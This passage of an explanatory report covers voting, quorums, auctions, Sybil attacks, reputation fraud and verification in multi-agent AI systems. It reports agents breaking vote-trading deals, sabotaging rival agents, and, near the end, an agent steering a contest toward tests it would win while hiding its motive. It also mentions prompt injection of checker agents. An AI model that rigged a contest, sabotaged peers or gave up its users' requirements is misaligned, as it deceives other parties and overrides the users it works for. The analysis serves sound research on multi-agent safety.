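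An agent's record as a worker also poorly predicted how well it would manage. GPT-4o contributed to the pool in 99.7% of cases when there was no manager, yet ranked fifth of the six models as a manager. Grok contributed only 16% of the time, but groups it managed earned nearly as much as groups managed by Claude. Seyedin and colleagues ran each set-up only five times and did not report how much the results varied, so small differences are not reliable.

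They also found that showing agents one another's model families didn't affect cooperation, which seems to conflict with the factions in the leader elections. But the two studies used different models and measured different things. Agents can pay into a pool without first agreeing on a leader, so factions might delay a vote without reducing payments.

### Permission by quorum

When agents vote on whether to allow an action, they can require a quorum, meaning approval from at least k of n agents. For example, if any payment above 1,000 needs approval from three of five agents, two dishonest agents can't push a payment through without an honest agent's approval. They can't block a payment either, because the three honest agents can approve it without them.

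In general, dishonest agents need k members to force an approval and n − k + 1 to block one. The choice of k therefore trades one danger against the other:

| Approvals needed out of five | Dishonest agents that can't force approval | Dishonest agents that can't block approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | up to 1 | up to 3 |
| 3 | up to 2 | up to 2 |
| 4 | up to 3 | up to 1 |
| 5 | up to 4 | 0 |

A firm might require four approvals for an irreversible payment and accept that two broken or dishonest agents could block it.

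Conflicting requests need a stricter rule. Suppose the budget covers B's request or C's, but not both, and the five approvers send in their approvals separately. Two honest agents approve B's request and the other two approve C's. If the fifth is dishonest and approves both, each request has three approvals and the firm overspends. To prevent this, any two quorums must have at least one honest agent in common. Two quorums of size k share at least 2k − n agents. With f dishonest agents, the group therefore needs

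2k − n > f and n − k ≥ f

where the second condition stops the dishonest agents from blocking everything. Together these require n to be at least 3f + 1. Four approvers with a quorum of three can tolerate one dishonest agent, and seven with a quorum of five can tolerate two. The firm could make do with fewer if one trusted program kept track of the budget.

The payment service can check each agent's signature separately or check a single threshold signature. Threshold signatures build on a method Adi Shamir published in 1979 for splitting a secret. For a quorum of two, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each agent knows one other point on the line. An agent learns nothing about the secret from its own point, but any two points determine the line. A quorum of three uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

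In a threshold signature scheme, each agent holds a share of a signing key, and the agents never need to put the whole key together. Each agent uses its share to compute part of a signature. If the threshold is three, any three parts combine into a complete signature, and someone who breaks into only one or two agents can't sign anything. Many schemes hide which agents signed, so a firm that wants to know who approved a payment has to keep a separate log.

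A quorum protects the firm only if the agents can fail separately. Suppose a planted instruction has a 0.5% chance of fooling an agent, the lowest rate in the Gray Swan tests. If the five approvers fail independently, the chance that it fools three or more is about 1 in 800,000. If they are copies of one model and the instruction fools either all of them or none, the chance is 1 in 200, the same as with a single approver.

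### When a majority is more reliable than its members

Independence also matters when agents vote on a question that has a right answer, such as whether a supplier's bill is genuine. Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If agents vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three agents is right 78.4% of the time, and a vote of five is right 83.7% of the time. By Condorcet's jury theorem, voting improves accuracy when each agent is more likely to be right than wrong, and reduces it when each is more likely to be wrong. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35.2% of the time.

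Three copies of a model that always make the same mistakes stay at 70%, because the second and third votes add nothing. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves the same for a group of any size. Most real groups fall between these extremes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of N is worth:

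N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two agents' votes. If ρ is 0.5, three agents are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred to just under 2. The formula measures how much chance affects the vote count, so it doesn't translate directly into accuracy. But it explains why adding agents soon stops helping. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also makes this point.

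Different models make many of the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. Accurate models also had more similar errors, so a committee of the best models may have fewer independent opinions.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal knowledge. Their majority vote was correct on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the majority vote often reflected a shared misconception.

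Voting works better when the agents that are wrong give different answers. If each agent in a large group answers an open question independently, with a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 10% chance of giving each of six wrong ones, the right answer will usually get the most votes even though most agents are wrong.

### Talking before voting

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested whether it helps to let agents discuss a question before they vote. Five copies of a small model were given seven sets of questions. The copies either voted on their first answers or spent two, three or five rounds reading some or all of the others' answers and revising their own before voting.

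With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, an immediate vote 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. The gap between voting and debate was widest in arithmetic, where Qwen scored 99% with an immediate vote and 76% after two rounds in which every agent read all the others' answers.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent's belief resembles an urn of balls. Suppose an agent's urn has 7 balls for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 70% of the time. It then hears from another agent that is also right 70% of the time, and adds a ball for the answer it hears. Its chance of being right rises to 8/11 if the other agent was right and falls to 7/11 if not. On average, the chance is

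0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7

which is the same as before. Mathematicians call a quantity that stays the same on average in this way a martingale. Debate in this model doesn't make the agents any more accurate, but it does make their answers more alike, which leaves a later vote with fewer independent opinions to count.

The model assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons behind them. If agents could recognise a good argument, debate should help. Results from a test where agents played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, hint at this. On medical questions, the best debate scored 84.2% and an immediate vote scored 82.4%. Choi and colleagues also tried telling agents to keep an answer that matched the majority's. This raised the average score after two rounds of debate from about 73% to 76%, still slightly below the score for an immediate vote.

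*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with consensus, where agents revise a single answer until enough of them accept it. Three agents running on Llama 3 8B used each of seven decision rules. Voting scored 13.2 percentage points higher on reasoning tasks, while consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge questions.

Voting's lead on reasoning varied widely by test. It was 26.4 points on murder mysteries and 13.1 on reading comprehension, but only 0.2 on a third test. On the mysteries, agents that sought consensus did about as well as a single agent. They may have accepted an early draft too readily, since consensus took 1.42 rounds on average. Voting took 3.38, partly because the rules didn't allow a vote until the third round. Consensus worked better when a reading question had no answer in the text, because each agent had a chance to object.

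Kaesberg and colleagues also found that approval voting, where agents can vote for as many answers as they like, failed to reach a decision in 59% of cases. The agents often approved every answer, which left the answers tied. Agents might approve permissions just as readily, and a quorum of them would then let almost anything through. In a further test, more rounds of discussion before the vote slightly lowered accuracy, while more agents slightly raised it.

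Both studies used small models that are now old. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, describes other ways to end a debate. A judge can weigh the arguments, or more confident agents can have more votes. Weighting by confidence would give overconfident models extra influence, just as auctions gave them extra work.

### Following the agent that knows best

If one agent knows much more than the others, the group should follow it. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams do this. Four models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. In some runs, the researchers told the team which member was the most expert on that question. The table gives the share of correct answers on five tests of 100 questions each.

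| Test | Best single model | Team without the hint | Team told who the expert is | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Very hard questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

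Pappu and colleagues emphasise that teams fell short of their experts by up to 41.1%. That figure compares teams without the hint with an ideal team that always picks a member with the right answer. Teams without the hint scored about 10 points below the best single model in mathematics and only slightly below it elsewhere. Teams with the hint beat the best single model on four of the five tests. But the researchers needed the correct answers to choose the expert for each question, and a firm wouldn't have them.

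Teams did worse on exercises from research on human groups, such as ranking 15 items by how useful they would be after a shipwreck. One agent received an expert's reasoning about the items. The team's ranking had 56% more error than that agent's own, and 59% more when the other agents knew it was the expert. In a similar exercise set on the Moon, the expert explained why a heating unit should stay low on the list, but another agent proposed moving it to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more tended to do worse, and larger teams fell further behind their experts. These exercises used two older, cheaper models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

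Compromise may also protect a team from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the ranking, the team did only slightly worse, perhaps because the other agents diluted its influence by compromising. Training agents to defer to experts could weaken this protection, since a dishonest agent could claim to be an expert.

A group can let agents delegate their votes to an expert instead of hoping they will follow the expert in discussion. Suppose two agents are each right 60% of the time and a third is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote is right 79.2% of the time, but if the two weaker agents delegate their votes to the third, the group is right 90% of the time.

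Delegation can also make a group less accurate. Suppose eight agents are right 70% of the time and a ninth is right 80% of the time. If everyone votes, the majority is right about 91.5% of the time. If the eight delegate their votes to the ninth, accuracy falls to 80%, even though each delegated to a more reliable voter than itself.

In *Liquid Democracy* (2018), Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia model voters who choose between a right and a wrong option and may delegate only to more reliable neighbours in a network. They proved that if voters delegate using only what they know about their neighbours, no rule can clearly improve decisions in some large groups without doing real harm in others. The harm comes when a few voters collect too many votes. A limit on how many votes one agent may hold can prevent this and would also make it less rewarding to bribe or deceive a single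 agent, but someone has to oversee the whole network to enforce the limit.

### Voting for something other than the favourite

Agents can also manipulate a vote by misreporting what they want. Suppose seven agents elect a leader from three candidates, and the candidate with the most first-choice votes wins.

| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | X | Y | Z |
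| 2 | Y | X | Z |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

If everyone votes honestly, X wins with three votes, and the two agents that prefer Z get the result they like least. If they both vote for Y instead, Y wins with four votes, a result they prefer. If the rules settled a tie between X and Y in Y's favour, only one of them would need to switch.

A different voting rule may just change which agents gain by lying. Under the Borda count, each agent gives 2 points to its first choice and 1 to its second. If every agent votes honestly, Y gets 9 points, X gets 8 and Z gets 4, so Y wins. But if the three agents that prefer X rank Y last, X wins with 8 points to Z's 7 and Y's 6.

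Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) restates their theorem, which covers any rule that picks one winner from ranked ballots without using chance, provided at least three options can win. Under any such rule, either one voter always gets its way, or a voter can sometimes get a result it prefers by misreporting its ranking.

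The theorem doesn't apply to some decisions. With only two options, an agent can't gain by voting against the one it prefers, so it has no reason to lie in a yes-or-no vote on a permission. A group can also pick one ballot at random and follow it, which makes honesty the best choice but gives Z a two-in-seven chance of winning. Second-price auctions are another exception because the theorem assumes that agents may rank the outcomes in any order, while an agent in an auction always prefers more money and less work.

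The lies in the example harm some agents and help others. In direct votes, Y would beat X by four to three and Z by five to two. So when the supporters of Z switch to Y, they elect the candidate that majorities prefer, but when the supporters of X manipulate the Borda count, they stop Y from winning.

An AI agent that knows the other ballots could find such lies with a short program that tries every possible ranking, since five candidates allow only 120. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, whom Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite, trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate votes with limited information. The networks learned to exploit the Borda count fairly easily but had more trouble with instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate and recounts until one remains.

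Nobody seems to have measured how often language models lie about their preferences to gain from a vote. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues found no peer-reviewed study that reports such rates. They designed a test with 600 small elections, half of which give one voter a chance to gain by lying. They haven't yet published results for any model. In the elections where lying can help, a random ballot improves the result for that voter 22% of the time, so a model would have to do better than that to show any skill. The test also measures how often a model misreports its preferences when it has nothing to gain.

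### Trading votes

Agents can trade votes even when each vote has only two options. Suppose B wants access to the ledger and C wants permission to send mail. Each opposes the other's request, and A opposes both. If everyone votes honestly, both requests fail two to one. If B and C agree to vote for each other's requests, both pass, even though a majority opposes each one.

Seyedin and colleagues ran elections in which some agents offered favours for votes. When the manager's post carried no salary, only Claude and Qwen offered private deals, at rates of 20 and 12 per 100 turns. When it carried a salary, all the models except GPT-4o offered them, five of the six, and Qwen's rate rose to 26. The instructions told agents to maximise their own earnings and said that candidates could send private deal messages, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would have thought of offering deals themselves.

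Agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from the vote to the reward. The voter broke the deal in 39% of cases and the manager in 33%.

Agents may also exchange votes without making an offer. In *NomicLaw* (2025), agents proposed rules, argued for them and voted. The researchers counted how often an agent voted for another that had just supported it. Groups that ran on one model showed more tit-for-tat than groups that mixed models. Agents in mixed groups changed their votes more often, in 72% of consecutive rounds compared with 43%. A returned vote doesn't prove a trade, because two agents may simply agree.

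Secret ballots make vote trades harder to enforce, since C can't check whether B voted as promised. Secret ballots work well for electing a leader. When agents vote on permissions, a firm may prefer a record of who approved what, so that it can find the agents that let a bad payment through. But the same record lets B prove to C that it kept its side of a deal. The firm could prevent this by revealing the votes only to an auditor outside the group.

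## Fake identities, reputation and proof of finished work

An auditor who can see every vote may still not know how many agents cast them, because an agent can often get a second identity just by opening another account. Its owner can run a copy of the agent behind each name or let one agent act under all of them. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. An orchestrator knows how many sub-agents it has started, but in a market, a network of favours or a vote open to strangers, perhaps nobody knows how many agents are taking part.

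### What a second name is worth

When agents vote, one that registers extra names gets an extra vote for each. Agents A and B could outvote C two to one and assign all three tasks to it. But if C registers two more names, it has three of the five votes and can assign all the tasks to A and B. Free registration also defeats quorums, because one owner can register as many approvers as it needs.

A bidder in an auction can use false names to lower the price it pays. Suppose a firm sells two slots, each giving an agent an hour to query a busy database. Each slot is worth 6 to agent A, so both are worth 12. Agent B's query takes two hours, so the pair is worth 8 to B and a single slot is worth nothing. Under the VCG rule, A wins both slots and pays 8, the value that B loses because A takes them.

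Now suppose A poses as two agents, A1 and A2, that each bid 6 for one slot. Without A1, the best use of the slots would be to give both to B, for a value of 8. With A1 there, the other bidders get a value of 6, from A2's slot. A1 therefore pays 8 − 6 = 2, and so does A2. If A knows B's bid, it can do even better by exaggerating:

| How A bids | What A pays for both slots |
|---|---|
| One name, 12 for the pair | 8 |
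| Two names, 6 for a slot each | 4 |
| Two names, 8 for a slot each | 0 |

In the last case, either name's bid matches B's by itself, so the other name appears to leave nobody worse off. A would therefore get both slots free, even if they were worth only 1 to it.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) analysed this fraud in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*. In their example, a bidder pays 10 instead of 12 by using a second name. They proved that no auction for several items can always give the items to the bidders that value them most and also leave nobody with a reason to use false names.

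The numbers above show why. If A1 and A2 were two real agents, an auction that rewards honesty couldn't charge either of them much more than 2, because a bid just above 2 would still have won. So it can't charge a single agent much more than 4 for both slots, or that agent would pose as two. At that price, an agent that values each slot at only 3 would gain by claiming to value each at 6, and would beat B even though B values the pair more.

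VCG is safe from false names if having more bidders already in the auction never increases the value a new bidder adds. Here, adding A1 to an auction with only B leaves the total value at 8, but then adding A2 raises it to 12. The problem arises because B needs both slots. If the slots were identical and no bidder valued a second one more than its first, a bidder would gain nothing by splitting its bid.

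The firm could make a second name useless by always selling the slots as a pair. But if two real agents each wanted one slot at a value of 6, the pair would go to B for a value of 8, when selling the slots separately would have given 12. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) proposes an auction that resists false names. In simulations it did better than always selling the pair, though it doesn't guarantee the best allocation. *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms* (Yokoo, 2010) reports that researchers later designed such auctions for buyers too. A firm hiring agents for several tasks at once would need one of these.

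### Starting again with a clean record

An agent that trades favours would use a new name mainly to get rid of its old one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studied this in a game where agents meet in random pairs over many rounds. If both agents cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, it loses 1 and the other gets 2. If neither cooperates, both get nothing. Everyone can look up what each name has done.

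If agents can't change their names, the group can keep everyone cooperating by refusing to cooperate for one round with any agent that has just cheated. If agents can change names freely, a cheater can collect its payoff of 2, take a new name and cheat again in the next round.

The group can deter agents from cheating and then changing names by making newcomers "pay their dues". Established agents take advantage of newcomers, which have to cooperate anyway to earn a good record. An agent that cheats gains 1, but under a new name it gets −1 in the next round instead of at least 1, so it loses more than it gained. This works as long as the agent will probably still be around for the next round.

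Distrusting all newcomers also penalizes the honest ones, which is a real loss to the group. The group could instead trust newcomers until somebody cheats and then stop cooperating entirely, but a single mistake or malicious agent would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that when agents have limited lifetimes and sometimes make mistakes, no arrangement in a large group can sustain much more cooperation than distrusting all newcomers does.

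If a system pays for favours with credits and gives each newcomer some to start with, a cheat can open accounts, spend the credits and never do any work.

### Making names scarce or expensive

The most direct defence is to limit how many names each person or firm can have. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers". A certificate provider checks who someone is and issues them one identifier for each area of activity, such as a market. The market can check the certificate without learning the person's real name. A cheat therefore can't return to the same market under a new name, though it can use a different name in another market.

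People could still lend or sell their identifiers, and an owner could set up several firms. A firm may have good reasons to run fifty agents. It can give each its own name for keeping records, as long as the fifty share one vote and the auctioneer treats their bids as coming from one bidder.

A market operator can also charge for each name. In Friedman and Resnick's game, an agent that cheats under a new name every round earns 2 per round, while an honest agent earns 1. A fee above 1 therefore leaves the cheater worse off, because it pays every round and the honest agent pays only once. But the fee also keeps out honest agents that expect to earn less than the fee. Slow registration has a similar effect, but it wastes everyone's time, whereas a fee is income for whoever collects it.

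The right fee depends on what an extra name is worth. In the auction for access slots, A saved 4 by bidding 6 under each of two names, so a fee of 5 would deter it from registering a second name for that auction alone. It could still profit by using the name in two auctions.

Deposits cost honest agents less because they get the money back. Suppose C can earn a fee of 7 for T3, which costs it 4 to do. If C reports the work as done without doing it, it saves 4, but if the client finds out, C loses the fee and its deposit D. With s as the chance of getting caught, cheating doesn't pay if

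s × (7 + D) > 4

If the client catches half of all false reports, a deposit of just over 1 is enough. If it catches one in five, the deposit has to be more than 13, almost twice the fee.

In the procedure that Tomašev and colleagues propose, a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) holds both the payment and C's deposit. The client has a fixed period to challenge the work, and must match C's deposit to do so. If the client doesn't challenge the work in time, C gets its money, so a client can't withhold payment just by staying silent. If software can't settle a challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the funds.

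C can get around this by delivering work whose faults appear only after the period ends. A client with weak evidence may also decide not to risk its own deposit. And if anyone can join the panel, C can join it under several names.

A deposit can also cover the cost of replacing an agent that drops out. If C wins T3 for a payment of 5 and then quits, a new second-price auction between A and B would cost the client 7, and C's deposit could pay the difference.

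*AgentValve* (2026) instead allows extra names but keeps them from helping an attacker. Agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another, and these limits determine how much a group can gain. If honest agents extend a total of 10 units of trust to an attacker's group, a thousand fake members still share only those 10 units, however much they claim to trust one another. The drawback is that an honest newcomer needs an established agent to vouch for it.

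### Credentials for particular skills

Even if each agent has only one name, a client needs to know what the agent can do. Tomašev and colleagues suggest signed credentials. For example, an AI consortium might test an agent on legal translation and sign a statement that it passed. The agent keeps the statement and shows it to clients, who check the signature. Clients can also issue credentials by signing a statement that the agent completed a certain task to a certain specification.

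A signature proves who issued a credential, but the issuer might be careless or might be the agent itself under another name. Clients therefore have to decide which issuers to trust. A genuine credential can also go out of date, since an agent's owner can pass a test with an expensive model and then run a cheaper one under the same name.

Some systems have no issuer. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, built on a blockchain. It assigns tasks according to an agent's reputation, skills and current workload. When agents register, they list their own skills as tags, such as "Data Classification", and the software checks whether these match the task's tags. This check confirms only that an agent claimed the skill. The system updates each agent's reputation and skill ratings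 after every task, which could expose false claims.

Qi and colleagues report that, over 50 simulated rounds with agents based on GPT-4, success rates rose and tasks went to better-suited agents. The simulation is evidence that feedback can improve task assignment, but not that the system would withstand owners who register fake agents for profit.

### How agents earn and abuse a reputation

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, the public record of what an agent has done, from trust, a client's judgement of whether that record is good enough for a given task. Clients supply most of the record by reporting whether the agent finished on time, kept to its limits and did good work. A blockchain can stop anyone from altering these reports later, but it can't verify that they were true when submitted.

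An agent can build a good record by accepting only easy tasks, trading good ratings with other agents, or hiring itself under another name. A client can also hurt a rival by giving the rival's agent a real task and falsely reporting that it failed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest also scoring how an agent works, including how clearly it explains its reasoning, but a language model's explanation doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

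A good record is also a poor guide if an agent behaves well only until the stakes are high. An agent that expects to earn 1 on each of 50 future tasks loses at most 50 if it ruins its reputation. If a task lets it steal 500, protecting its reputation is not enough reason to be honest. Tomašev and colleagues would cap the value of transactions for agents with little reputation and raise the cap as their reputation grows. The cap would have to apply to an agent's total across all clients, because otherwise it could cheat ten of them at once for 50 each.

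### Public ratings in live use

The largest live test so far is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains. It has registries for identity, reputation and validation. The validation registry would store independent checks of agents' work. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

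| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

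Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts traced back to the same original source of funds. This doesn't prove that one person controlled them, since unrelated people can get their first funds from the same place. But the largest groups also gave agent after agent the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

The registry doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this by rating from another account. Reviewers don't have to show that they used the agent, and at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had no proof of payment or link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the type of payment that agents there commonly use.

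One rating can be enough to change an agent's average completely, because the registry accepts almost any number as a score. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them and an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 100 would prevent this, but an owner could still submit several top ratings. To raise the average of n ratings from m to a target t, it needs

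k = n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with two ratings that average 80 needs two more to reach 90. On each blockchain, the typical agent needed only one. The cost of that rating on Base was about 1/259 of the median amount that agents there had received in payments, which was itself only $0.70.

The standard's designers expected clients to choose which reviewers to trust, and other services to calculate better scores, rather than have clients rely on a simple average. Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-rating systems this would require didn't exist yet. They recommend medians, limits on the influence of accounts with the same source of funds, and proof of a payment or task. They haven't tested these changes, and an owner can still get proof of payment by using one of their accounts to pay another. The study also doesn't show whether any client lost money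 by trusting a false score.

The validation registry might provide better evidence, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on the three blockchains. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers only identity and reputation because the validation registry held too little data. So there are no results yet from live use showing whether independent checks would make these ratings more reliable.

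### Proving that the work is done

A client that can verify the result needs to rely less on an agent's reputation. Tomašev and colleagues describe four ways to verify it: the client inspects the result directly, several agents reach agreement on it, a third party checks it, or the agent supplies a cryptographic proof.

The client's own inspection works best when there is a clear test, as with the totals in C's expense list. But a test can miss problems it wasn't designed to check for. An agent could deliver a program that passes every test but contains a hidden weakness that the agent can exploit later.

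Replication means giving the same task to several agents and comparing their answers. If A, B and C all do T3, the work takes 5 + 7 + 4 = 16 agent-hours instead of 4. Tomašev and colleagues suggest rewarding the agents whose answer matches the majority's. This encourages honesty only if each agent expects the others to do the work. If A and B approve a result without reading it, C earns nothing for finding an error, so it earns more by approving the result too. An agent that holds two of the three places under different names can decide the majority answer alone.

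Replication also works only if the client can compare the answers. Two agents adding up the same bills should get the same total, but two good marketing plans may have nothing in common.

If the client lacks the expertise or access to check the work, it can hire an auditing agent, a human expert or a panel. The contractor may try to bribe the checker, or use prompt injection if the checker is an AI agent. Neither works on ordinary software that compares totals, but such software can check less of the work.

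In a chain of agents, a check also has to establish who is liable for a failure. If C passes work to D and D gets it wrong, the orchestrator can claim compensation from C, and C can claim it from D. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that at certain points in a long chain, an agent must either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. Liability is hard to enforce if C has no deposit and can disappear by changing its name.

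Cryptography can prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. Suppose agent C has to add up salaries that the client isn't allowed to see. C can run an agreed program on the salary file and produce a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data that the client can check quickly. The proof shows that the program gave this total for this file, but not that the file is genuine or that the program does what the client needs. Similarly, a proof that a particular language model wrote a report wouldn't show that the report is true.

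These proofs take extra computing power, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that poorer users would have to go without them. They want a minimum level of reliability for everyone and compulsory checks for some kinds of work, such as financial transactions. Otherwise, agents that skip safety checks could undercut those that run them.

Some tasks can't be checked conclusively. If C says it has deleted its copy of a customer list, the client can look in the places it knows about but can't rule out another copy. A forecast may take a year to prove right or wrong. The quality of a logo is partly a matter of taste, so a panel can give an opinion but can't prove the logo is good. Open-ended research is hard to verify because an agent that reports finding nothing may have searched badly or not at all.

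Splitting such a task into smaller parts may make it possible to test some of them, for example by checking whether C searched every database on a list. For parts that can't be tested, the client can use an agent it already knows, hold the deposit for longer or do the work itself. Tomašev and colleagues also propose lowering an agent's reputation when an error is found after the dispute period, which gives the agent a reason to correct old mistakes if it still uses the same name.

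## How agents divide work when no one sets the rules

Reputation systems, auctions and elections all need someone to write their rules. Agents that share only a place to post messages have to work out for themselves who does what and whether one agent's plan binds the others. Two accounts from August 2026 describe examples of this. In one, Anthropic set up groups of agents to see how well they would cooperate. In the other, OpenAI's agents started cooperating during a test in which each was supposed to work alone.

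### Up to eighty agents and one game

For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers repeated the experiment with five Claude models.

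The researchers also compared three sets of instructions. In the first, they told the agents to form teams and work together. In the second, they said which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In the third, they made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

The three sets of instructions made little difference to the games, which were all bad. The games didn't run at human speed, were hard to learn and had baffling interfaces. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games. Comparing such games doesn't show which instructions organised the work best, and neither do the published measures of coordination, which are averages over all three sets.

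The choice of model mattered more. Agents submitted their changes as pull requests, which an agent then had to merge into the main version of the game. In swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The share of changes merged fell as swarms grew, most steeply for these two models.

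Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because their agents stayed out of one another's files. To measure this, Anthropic calculated how much of each file other agents had written, then averaged the result over an agent's files, giving more weight to files that the agent had mostly written itself. If C wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 in another, its score would be

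0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

A score near 0 means an agent works almost alone. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high rate of merging with relatively high sharing. Agents that keep to their own files have a tacit agreement that prevents conflicts without a leader. This works less well when the parts of a project have to change together.

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) found a larger effect from how a group is organised. Across 25,000 tasks and groups of 4 to 256 agents, groups did best when agents acted in a fixed order but chose their own roles. They did 14% better than groups with central coordination and 44% better than groups where everything was left to the agents, though weaker models did better with a rigid structure. The fixed order may have had more effect than Anthropic's instructions because it was part of the procedure, while the chief executive's authority existed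 only in a prompt.

### When everyone has the same idea

A fixed order also helps because copies of one model tend to make the same choice. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created code branches with the same name. When Anthropic asked another swarm to have each agent build something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, even though the agents could talk to one another.

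Suppose A, B and C are copies of one model and each has to pick one of three tasks. If they all think T1 looks best, they all start on T1. If they pick at random, the chance that they choose three different tasks is only 3!/3³, or about 22%. If they pick in turn and can see what the others have taken, they always cover all three.

Agents that compete for a limited resource can do more harm by thinking alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each checked the queue up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

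A swarm can still do well when its members don't depend on one another's work. Anthropic asked 45 agents to search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and to review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings counted. The agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that worked independently found 21 using 6.5 million.

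The swarm used about 100,000 tokens per flaw it found, and the independent agents used about 310,000. But the researchers had told the independent agents to look only in each project's core code, and about half of the flaws the swarm found were elsewhere. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. So the swarm's advantage came largely from its freedom to choose where to look, and the comparison doesn't show how much the forum helped.

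### Conflicting orders and a rigged contest

Agents can also receive conflicting instructions. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. It ran this four-hour test 120 times per model. The agents soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work.

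Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, and others ended when all but one agent gave up. In other runs, the agents realized their instructions conflicted, agreed to stop and asked for a person to decide. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, but in some of these, one agent first won by force and then undid the damage. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved.

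In several runs, agents using Mythos 5 agreed to hold a contest for the best-performing version of the program. The agent writing in the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but that Rust would probably win. In its reasoning, it warned itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The other two agents accepted the result and gave up their versions.

The other agents agreed to the contest, but the Rust agent manipulated them into it, since its plan depended on their not noticing why it wanted those tests. An agent that sets the order of votes can gain an advantage in a similar way. The losing agents also had no right to give up the languages their users had asked for, because those users had no say in the contest.

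### A board for agents that should have worked alone

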